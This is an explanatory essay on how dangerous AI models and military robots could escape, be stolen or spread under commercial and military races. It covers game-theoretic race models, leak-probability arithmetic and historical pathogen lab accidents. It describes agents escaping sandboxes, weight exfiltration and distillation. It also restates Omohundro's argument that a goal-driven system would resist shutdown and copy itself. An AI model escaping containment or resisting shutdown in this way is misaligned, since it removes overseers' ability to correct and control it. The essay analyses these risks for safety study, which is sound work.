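# Escape, theft and spread of dangerous AI and military robots under commercial and military competition

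## The argument, and the ways a dangerous system can get out

Companies and armed forces build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots that could do serious harm outside their makers' control. Since the early 2010s, some researchers have argued that competition between firms for customers and between states for military advantage makes the loss of such a system likely, and that nobody can recall it afterwards. Loss here can mean that a program acts on computers its developer never meant it to touch, that a spy copies a file, or that a retreating army leaves a working drone in a field. These events have different causes, so an argument that fits one may fail for another.

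### Models, weights and agents

The AI systems in question are mostly large neural networks, which engineers call models. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, until its outputs are close to what the developer wants. These numbers, called weights, are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so that they can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. The developer has none of these controls over a copy running elsewhere, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in.

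A model by itself only produces outputs. When a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it becomes an AI agent, which can take a series of actions on computers on its own. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an environment that should have no access to outside systems.

### What a military robot consists of

An uncrewed system is a military aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard; the flying ones are drones. It has a body with an engine and a payload, components such as cameras, radios and computer chips, and software that steers it. Trained people plan its missions, repair it, load it and often fly it. Many of the components are ordinary commercial goods. For example, the Russian Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target. It tracks targets with a computing module from the American chip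 company Nvidia, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024).

Under remote piloting, a person flies the machine from a distance through a radio or satellite link. The American Predator and Reaper are among the best-known examples (Gartzke, 2019). Jamming the link cuts the pilot off. Autonomy means that software acts without waiting for a person, and a machine can be autonomous in some functions but not others. The MAARS Grey Muzzle, a ground robot that carries machine guns, navigates between waypoints by itself but cannot fire until a human acts. The Israeli Harpy searches an area for radars whose exact positions were unknown at launch and attacks the ones it finds. It is therefore an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation.

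Some functions are much easier to automate than others. A drone can navigate using a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, satellite positioning, and a radar that shows which altitudes are clear. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that a driverless car must also predict where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is going. Telling a soldier from a farmer is a different problem from either. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a given weapon does on its own because governments and manufacturers describe their targeting software vaguely, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain.

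### The routes out

In an **accidental escape**, an agent gets outside the limits its developer set, though nobody intended it to. It may find a gap in the sandbox while pursuing its assigned task, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. The weights normally stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop the agent but cannot undo what it has already done, such as taking data or planting software on someone else's machine.

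**Exfiltration of weights.** An intruder or an employee copies the model's files. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice right away. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that copying a system is as simple as copy and paste, so a leak or hack could quickly put it beyond its developers' control. There is no practical way to reverse the theft, and police may seize one copy without learning how many others exist. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, and the stolen version falls behind as newer models appear.

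**Theft of know-how.** Know-how includes training methods, code and engineers' experience. A rival that acquires it can't be made to forget it, but needs time to train a model or build a weapon from it. Know-how can also spread without theft. Early in the Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who then became the father of the Chinese rocket programme.

In **distillation**, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a developer's model, which copies part of the original's ability without access to its weights. An ordinary customer account may be enough to start. The developer can close the account to limit further collection, but the rival's model keeps the ability it has already copied.

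**Deliberate release.** A developer can publish a system's weights. It can take the download page down later, but it can't delete the copies other people have already made. Hendrycks and colleagues add that where several groups hold similar systems, the least cautious group may decide for everyone whether such a system gets out, since only one of them has to publish.

A dangerous system can get out through a sale, when a state or company exports a drone or licenses its software. The seller rarely gets the machine back, but it can withhold spare parts, munitions, training and updates, and the buyer's fleet may deteriorate without them. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers has more control, because it can end the service in a day.

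**Capture in battle** happens when troops pick up a crashed or abandoned machine. The captor gains one machine, and the original owner can sometimes destroy it first. Once the captor's engineers have taken it apart, they keep what they learned. If the onboard software is unencrypted, capture can also lead to exfiltration, because the captor can copy the drone's trained targeting model.

### Where the argument comes from

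Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, which begins from military and economic pressure. He published excerpts from the article as blog posts in February 2013. *Autonomous systems are imminent* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that requiring a human to approve each new action limits a system to human reaction times, which in some contests means losing. Milliseconds matter in high-frequency trading, and a missile defence such as Israel's Iron Dome has very little time to respond. Omohundro cites a 2010 US Air Force report that expected humans to be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030. Copying adds to the pressure, because an owner can multiply a profitable autonomous program at little cost, while a program that needs constant human help is expensive to multiply.

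In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) explains why such systems might be dangerous. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a perfectly rational version would try to prevent the unplugging, and would also gather resources and perhaps copy itself. This reasoning applies to machines that choose whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Experiments are needed to determine how far it describes present models. Omohundro compares stopping a harmful system to fighting a forest fire, which is fairly easy at the start and extremely hard later.

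In his posts, he connects competition with autonomy but not with leaks; he assumes that designs will at some point be widely available. Hendrycks and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, say more about the link between competition and leaks. They treat the "AI race" and "organisational risks" as separate sources of danger, and include accidental leaks and theft under the second. Near the end of their overview, they say that a race can make organisations careless, and that this carelessness can put a system into malicious hands.

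The same authors also give evidence that competition is not the only cause. They list three disasters that happened under little competitive pressure: the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Sverdlovsk is a poor example, because the Soviet military research facility there was part of a rivalry between states, even if it had no commercial competitors. The other two cases are harder to dismiss. If containment can fail even without much competitive pressure, slowing the race would reduce the danger but not remove it.

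Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the ways AI could harm whole societies by asking who is accountable. Their decision tree has six end points:

- creators too diffuse for anyone to be accountable;
- an impact bigger than the creators expected;
- an impact worse than they expected;
- wilful indifference to side effects;
- weaponisation by criminals;
- weaponisation by states.

A "lab leak" is listed under impacts bigger than expected. In the hypothetical example, a company generates a large body of artificial hate speech to test its filters and accidentally releases the text onto the internet. The generator is not released. The hypothetical example for criminals is someone adapting a delivery drone's software so that the drone can carry explosives.

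The tree fits awkwardly with the argument about races, because its "bigger than expected" branch is for creators who foresaw no major effect on society. A firm that knew its model was dangerous, skimped on security to keep up with a rival and then lost the weights would seem to belong under wilful indifference, where the remedy is outside regulation more than better foresight.

### The argument in five premises

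Put together, these pieces make an argument with five premises.

1. Competition shortens the time and money that developers spend on containment.
2. Containment fails at some rate.
3. Copies are cheap, and nobody can recall them.
4. Robots and computer networks give a copy the means to do harm.
5. Controls arrive late, after the system has spread.

The conclusion is that, with enough developers and enough years, a dangerous system will get loose and stay loose. The failure rate need not be high. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious failure every year. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. At 1% a year, it is still about 40%. These percentages are invented, and real failures would not be fully independent, since firms share suppliers and attackers, which would lower the totals somewhat. But a single failure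 is enough where nobody can recall a copy, so the argument requires easy copying as well as occasional accidents.

Competitive haste and failures of containment could each affect both AI models and robots. On containment, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that complex systems produce accidents through interactions that no one can fully foresee. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. A smaller accident happened at OpenAI when researchers cleaning up code reversed the sign of the reward they were using in training. Overnight, a model meant to write helpful text learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

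Software is easy to copy, but each additional drone needs its own motor, battery and warhead. Some of a robot's software may be its scarcest part, though. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military training data to limit autonomous weapons more than chips or programming talent will, so a stolen targeting model could save its new owner years of collecting data.

The means of doing harm also differ. A leaked model can act at once through the internet, while a robot can act only where it is, with the means it carries. On the problem of late controls, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats a comparison with nuclear weapons: governments led the development of the bomb, which needed large physical plants and changed over decades, whereas private companies lead in AI, which is digital and may change while diplomats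 are still negotiating.

### Joining models to robots

A leaked model and a captured drone are separate problems unless the model can direct such machines. To do so, the model's holder must have vehicles, or the model must gain access to someone else's. The model must also turn sensor data into steering and targeting commands quickly enough, either on the vehicle's own chip or over a link to a data centre. Someone must also recharge, rearm and repair the fleet.

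On-board chips are an obstacle to using the largest models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the V-Bat, a drone from the American company Shield AI that can fly in autonomous swarms, has an on-board computer that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. That is similar to a small Nvidia module that went on sale in 2023, and drones like it run models far smaller than the leading language models. Running a large model in a data centre avoids this limit, but the drone then needs a radio link that can be jammed, which is the problem that made autonomy attractive.

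Connecting general AI models to weapons looks easier at the level of command. Defence contractors already have software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and Fujimoto and Benz report that several have formed partnerships with AI companies to bring leading models into military applications. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe an extreme version of this in a fictional scenario where human operators command the first drone fleets remotely, then hand almost all control to AI as the fleets grow to tens of millions. The scenario illustrates a possible path without estimating its likelihood. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that computer systems were mostly decoupled from physical infrastructure, but each new connection between a general model and a weapon makes that less true.

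### The main doubts

Firms have strong reasons to guard their secrets, because a leaked model gives rivals the result of an expensive training run. Competition may therefore increase spending on security as well as reduce it. A thief who has the design or software for a weapon may still lack the factories, spare parts and crews to use it on any scale. Some controls have also held. Fujimoto and Benz recall that treaties eliminated entire classes of nuclear weapons, although they consider arms control in its present state unprepared for AI.

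## What models of technology races say about safety and leaks

The first two premises of the argument, that competition makes developers less careful and that containment fails at some rate, can both be expressed mathematically. Economists and political scientists have modelled the first as a game in which each player does the best it can, given what the others are doing. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own choice. Most of these models are about a technology that goes wrong when someone deploys it, but they are also relevant to leaks because a developer in a hurry may save time on containment as well as on testing.

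### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

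A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

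Take first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.2. A team that cut another 0.01 would gain 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 from winning more often and lose 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002 from extra disasters, so it has no reason to move. The winner then causes a disaster 80% of the time.

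If each team knows only its own capability x, strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble: the safety level is x / (en − e + 1). If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. Putting μ = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

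| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that fragmentation also shifts an industry's resources towards speed in a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the first model, however, extra teams can make the race slightly safer when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too.

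In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is always the safest case, which surprised them. They thought real AI teams were close to complete ignorance in 2013, because teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. Teams are less ignorant now that developers publish test scores with each new model.

### Whether it helps to know how far ahead the rival is

In that model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance when m is 5 and more than 99% when m is 50.

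More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. If they discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble, but if they discover that they are nearly level, both cut corners. With the model's example settings, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

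Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal without proving it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented some of the build-up. But this is one of only four races, hand-picked to illustrate the four combinations of a large or small gap with public or private information, and four are too few to test anything. In the missile case, "risk" also means a larger arsenal rather than a badly made one.

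The results are more hopeful when firms can keep reacting to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is moderate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

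In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy does harm by making it more tempting to break a truce. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms in this model can use information to catch a rival that has started racing again, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information only helps them judge how much safety to give up.

### Why safer technology can mean more total risk

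*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, finds that better safety engineering sometimes fails to help. In its model, each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 that rises at random over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, and at level 3 the technology is safe.

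In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits while the leader uses the weaker version. If they draw level, both deploy the powerful one.
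- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have immediately.

With the same settings, the total chance of disaster in the game is about 4% when the risk of a deployment is in the top range, 9% when it is in the middle range and 17% when it is just below the lower threshold. Engineers who reduced the risk of a deployment from 25% to 16% would therefore roughly quadruple the total chance of disaster. Reducing it from 40% to 25% would change nothing, because neither state deploys the dangerous version at either level. Below 17%, further reductions lower the total chance of disaster, because the states are already deploying the dangerous version.

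Economists call this risk compensation. Something similar could happen with containment if a better sandbox persuades a developer to run an agent it would otherwise have left alone. But this happens only where fear of an accident was holding someone back. Stafford and colleagues find that bitter rivals are more likely to deploy regardless, and in that case better safety is purely beneficial. They also look only at the least dangerous equilibrium for each setting, so the danger could be greater than these figures if rivals fail to coordinate.

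### Adding up the chance of a leak

None of this gives the chance that something leaks. For that, suppose that each developer has the same probability p of a serious leak in any year. It gets through one year without a leak with probability 1 − p. If leaks are independent, the probabilities multiply, so n developers all get through T years with probability (1 − p)<sup>nT</sup>. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

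1 − (1 − p)<sup>nT</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1% per developer per year. The chance of at least one leak over ten years is then 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26%, with three developers, and 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, with ten. The chance passes one half after 69 developer-years, which takes ten developers about seven years and three developers 23 years.

The overall chance of a leak depends mostly on p, the chance that a given developer has a leak in a given year, and accident records from other fields are only a rough guide to p. If p is 0.1%, ten developers have a 10% chance of at least one leak over ten years, compared with 63% if p is 1%.

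Shared suppliers and attackers also make independence doubtful. In the extreme case, where all ten developers always fail together, there are only ten chances for a leak instead of a hundred, and the probability of at least one leak falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. Leaks are then rarer, but each one happens at every developer at once, so the average number of leaks stays the same. Not knowing p also lowers the probability of at least one leak. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% for everyone, its average is still 1%, but the probability of at least one leak in a hundred developer-years is 47%.

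Learning can lower the chance of any leak occurring only if it happens before the first one. Suppose the first leak frightens all developers into cutting p, each developer's annual chance of a leak, to a quarter of its former level. The expected number of leaks over the hundred developer-years drops from 1.0 to about 0.7, but the chance of at least one remains 63%. If developers instead learn from near misses and p falls by a tenth every year, the chance of at least one leak over the ten years is about 48%.

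Competition could instead raise p. In the formula, adding developers increases the total chance of a leak even if p stays fixed. In most versions of Armstrong's model, it also reduces each team's safety. If going from three developers to ten doubled p to 2%, the total chance of a leak would be 87% rather than 63%. Nobody has measured whether competition weakens security that much.

### Who pays for security, and who suffers from a leak

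Stafford and Trager (2022) say in *The IAEA Solution* that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely shared risks. Security against leaks has the same problem, because the developer pays for guards, isolated computers and slower working practices, while strangers bear much of the harm if a dangerous system gets out. Economists call this cost to outsiders an externality.

In an invented example, a security upgrade costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cost the firm $1 billion, the upgrade saves it an average of $20 million a year, so a firm that counts only its own losses won't buy it. If the theft would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, the average saving to the firm and others combined is $220 million a year, far more than the upgrade costs.

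Now suppose that theft of the model would cost the firm $2 billion, because a rival would use it to wipe out the firm's lead. The upgrade then saves $40 million a year, so the firm buys it even if no law requires it. This is the best reason to doubt that competition always weakens security, though we would need evidence to know how well AI developers actually protect their models.

Firms have the strongest incentive to protect their newest weights and training methods, which rivals want most. An older model may still be useful to criminals after it has lost its commercial value. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, its developer keeps its lead over rivals, so the developer's losses come mainly from lawsuits, regulators and customers who leave. Governments are also vulnerable to theft. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US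 government developed.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh say that this restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. If a leak mostly hurts outsiders, the danger to a firm may be low even when the danger to everyone is high, and firms in the model race when the danger to them is low.

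A leak can also come from a developer that is losing the race. In an extension to their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's. Each state then invests less in safety, because its precautions slow only itself while its rival shares the benefit. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

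### How theft can speed up a race

A theft can make disaster more likely by shrinking the leader's lead. In Armstrong's model with public information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a spy halves the gap to 0.3, the leader halves its safety level to stay in front, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that thefts less ambitious than taking the weights could still erase a substantial part of a developer's lead.

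*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts a fictional example from *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development. The weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power, and a rush to copy and enlarge the system uses up the remaining safety margin. The scenario shows only that this sequence is conceivable.

Closing the gap between competitors can also make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most dangerous player is often a capable laggard that badly wants to win, because its only chance is to deploy a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. The paper predicts that a world without secrets would make such a laggard safer, but would also draw in weaker states that would otherwise have given up. This argument assumes that a state gains understanding along with capability, but someone who steals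 a finished model gets the capability without the years of tests that taught its developer where it fails.

There is a little evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired volunteers in a game where a Safe move advanced a player one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also added to the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither of the two preregistered hypotheses held up. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

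The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. It is fragile, because the effect of race position is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). A stronger pattern is that people played Unsafe more often when their opponent had done so in the previous round. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test harm to outsiders.

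Theft may also prevent a bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can share technical discoveries with a laggard that promises to avoid one dangerous kind of technology. A laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason to make that promise.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a thief as a player. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states keep the capability they start with, so a theft can only be represented as an outside change to the capability gap between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues name spying as a subject for later work. Another common simplification is to include only two players. The symmetric race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) leaves out private companies and smaller states, a limitation listed in the paper.

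Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models assume a trade-off between safety and speed, so they aren't evidence that it exists. The assumption is plausible for some kinds of containment, because researchers who are only allowed to use the weights on an isolated computer will work more slowly. Other protections cost money but take hardly any time, so a rich firm can buy them without falling behind.

Enmity and decisiveness also have no agreed measure, and the models' results depend on both. The historical evidence is ambiguous too. Fear of a German bomb is the standard example of a race that pushed scientists into danger, and physicists worried until the Trinity test in 1945 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Yet Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany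 would lose.

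## Accidents at laboratories that handle pathogens

To use the formula for the chance of a leak, we need to know how often containment fails. AI developers' record is too short to estimate this, but laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have a much longer one. Like AI developers, they hold things that can multiply if they escape, so a small mistake can harm people who never came near the building.

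### Counting infections and escapes

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched a medical database and three specialist collections for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. They also found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got past at least its first layer of containment. In 12 of these, it reached the outside world. Procedural errors, such as mishandling a sample or wearing the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections, and needle injuries caused another 7%.

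These totals can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many laboratories worldwide do this kind of work. A few events also account for much of the totals. One Salmonella outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories caused 109 of the 309 infections. Four in five infections involved microbes in the second-lowest of four risk groups, while 12 of the 16 escapes involved microbes in the second-highest.

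*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, including a few deliberate attacks. It covers only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The search was not systematic and drew on earlier lists, news articles and US government files that campaigners had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. An earlier review of the medical literature contained only three of the 71 events.

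Workers have reasons to keep quiet about accidents, since they may be blamed and their laboratory may lose funding. In Belgium, only three laboratory infections were public knowledge before an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012. According to Manheim and Lewis, respondents reported another 74 to 95, of which 19 to 26 involved fairly dangerous microbes such as the tuberculosis bacterium.

Canadian laboratories must report incidents by law, so their reports are a useful check on other counts. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada from 2000 to 2021, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in the last six of those years. Exposures, in which someone comes into contact with a pathogen but may not fall ill, are far more common. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*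 (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposure incidents between 2016 and 2022.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 exposure incidents in 2024, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences, which implies about 1,050 licences. If the number of licences was similar in earlier years, Canada's nine infections in six years work out to about 0.14% per licence per year. Most of those infections were Salmonella or E. coli, common causes of food poisoning, so the rate for a serious escape should be lower.

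Totals can differ widely even when the same researcher is involved. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), which Blacksell co-wrote, reports 712 infections for 2000 to 2024, up from 309 in the earlier count. The three extra years are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

### Filters, pipes and disinfectant

Some of the largest escapes began with poor maintenance. In 1979, workers at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran without it for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and nearby homes, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Most of the victims lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, though animals fell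 ill up to 60 kilometres away. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The plant violated the Biological Weapons Convention, so the Soviet government had a strong reason to hide the accident, and officials blamed contaminated meat. A Russian magazine wrote about an explosion at the site that November, and autopsies later confirmed that victims had inhaled the spores, which rarely happens in natural outbreaks. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years after it happened.

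In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England that the Institute for Animal Health shared with Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. Partly treated waste from Merial's plant leaked out of a damaged pipe, and floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud towards farms. The outbreak was discovered at a cattle farm, and genetic tests pointed to Pirbright because the virus was a 1967 strain that no longer circulated in nature. The disease infected animals at eight premises. The authorities culled 1,578 animals, and losses came to about £200 million.

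People at the Pirbright site had long known about the damaged pipework, and after the leak each organisation blamed the other. The leak is an example of the externality problem, because the site would have had to pay for repairs, while farmers and meat exporters bore much of the cost.

In 2019, a state-owned animal vaccine plant in Lanzhou, in north-west China, used expired disinfectant. Live Brucella bacteria, which cause a long-lasting fever, escaped in the plant's waste gas during July and August. The leak went unnoticed until November, when people at a veterinary institute downwind tested positive. A year later, the local health commission had reported 10,528 cases among 68,571 people tested, and no deaths.

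### Samples that were not what they seemed

Laboratories sometimes ship dangerous microbes believing they are harmless. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah shipped live anthrax to other laboratories because its procedure for killing the spores left some alive. A private laboratory in Maryland discovered the problem in May 2015 when bacteria grew from its sample. Blacksell and colleagues list no infections from the shipments.

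In 2004, researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with supposedly dead anthrax, and 49 of them quickly died. At around the same time, a private company mistakenly put the 1957 pandemic virus in kits for testing laboratories' skill at identifying flu strains. The kits went to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere. Manheim and Lewis record no infections, but many younger people had no immunity to that virus.

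Failures to kill a pathogen were also strongly associated with outbreaks in Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, a statistical analysis of 1,126 incidents. Of these, 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* gives an odds ratio of about 100 for outbreaks after such failures, compared with about 6 for leaks of waste water or airborne particles. The first figure may be so high partly because a failure to kill the microbes may never be discovered if nobody falls ill.

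### Infected workers

Within a year of the 2003 epidemic, six laboratory workers caught SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus. The first was a student in Singapore who was working with West Nile virus in August 2003. Investigators found that the West Nile samples contained SARS virus, the equipment was defective and the records were poor. None of the student's 84 contacts caught the disease.

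In December, a Taiwanese military scientist found a leaking waste bag in a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the strictest level. He was in a hurry to travel, so he cleaned up the leak without proper protection and became infected. He then flew to a conference in Singapore, but he too infected nobody else.

The other four workers were at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. Two students fell ill there in February 2004, apparently after one of them failed to inactivate a sample properly. In March, another student caught the virus even though she did not work with it, and took a train home while ill. Her mother died after caring for her, and a hospital nurse caught the virus and passed it to five more people. The nurse's illness led investigators back to the institute, where they found a fourth infected worker. Authorities quarantined 747 people, and the outbreak ended.

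The first joint report by China and the World Health Organization (WHO) left out the two February cases, although both students had been in hospital. Without the nurse, those infections might never have entered the public record.

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox in 1978 after catching it from a laboratory on the floor below hers. Manheim and Lewis write that she seems never to have entered the laboratory, and that how the virus reached her is still conjecture. Her illness revealed the escape, and hers is the only death they list. A laboratory's staff can therefore learn that containment has failed without finding out which part of it to repair.

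### The 1977 influenza and COVID-19

In 1977, a type of flu that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, infecting millions. It was mild and mostly affected people under about 20, because older people had already been exposed to similar strains. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* points out that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. A flu virus that had circulated in people or animals for 27 years should have changed much more, so someone had probably kept this one in a freezer.

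Researchers disagree about how the 1977 flu virus got out. Many of the samples, but not all, grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of flu viruses weakened for use in live vaccines. A swine flu scare in New Jersey in 1976 had also renewed interest in such vaccines. Dhawan and colleagues, in their review of outbreaks, treat an accidental laboratory release as established, whereas Manheim and Lewis leave open a vaccine trial, a research accident and even deliberate release. The difference matters for any comparison with AI because, if the virus came from a trial, doctors gave it to people on purpose, believing it was safe, and containment did not fail.

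The origin of COVID-19 is even less certain. The WHO's scientific advisory group considers a natural jump from animals to people the best-supported explanation, though it gives no percentages and says it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it asked for. The US Central Intelligence Agency said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. The first known cluster was in Wuhan, which has two major coronavirus laboratories, and some early cases were linked to a market that sold wildlife. Searches have found no infected intermediate animal or documented laboratory accident, so COVID-19 can't be used as evidence either way about how often pathogens escape.

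### The dispute over rates

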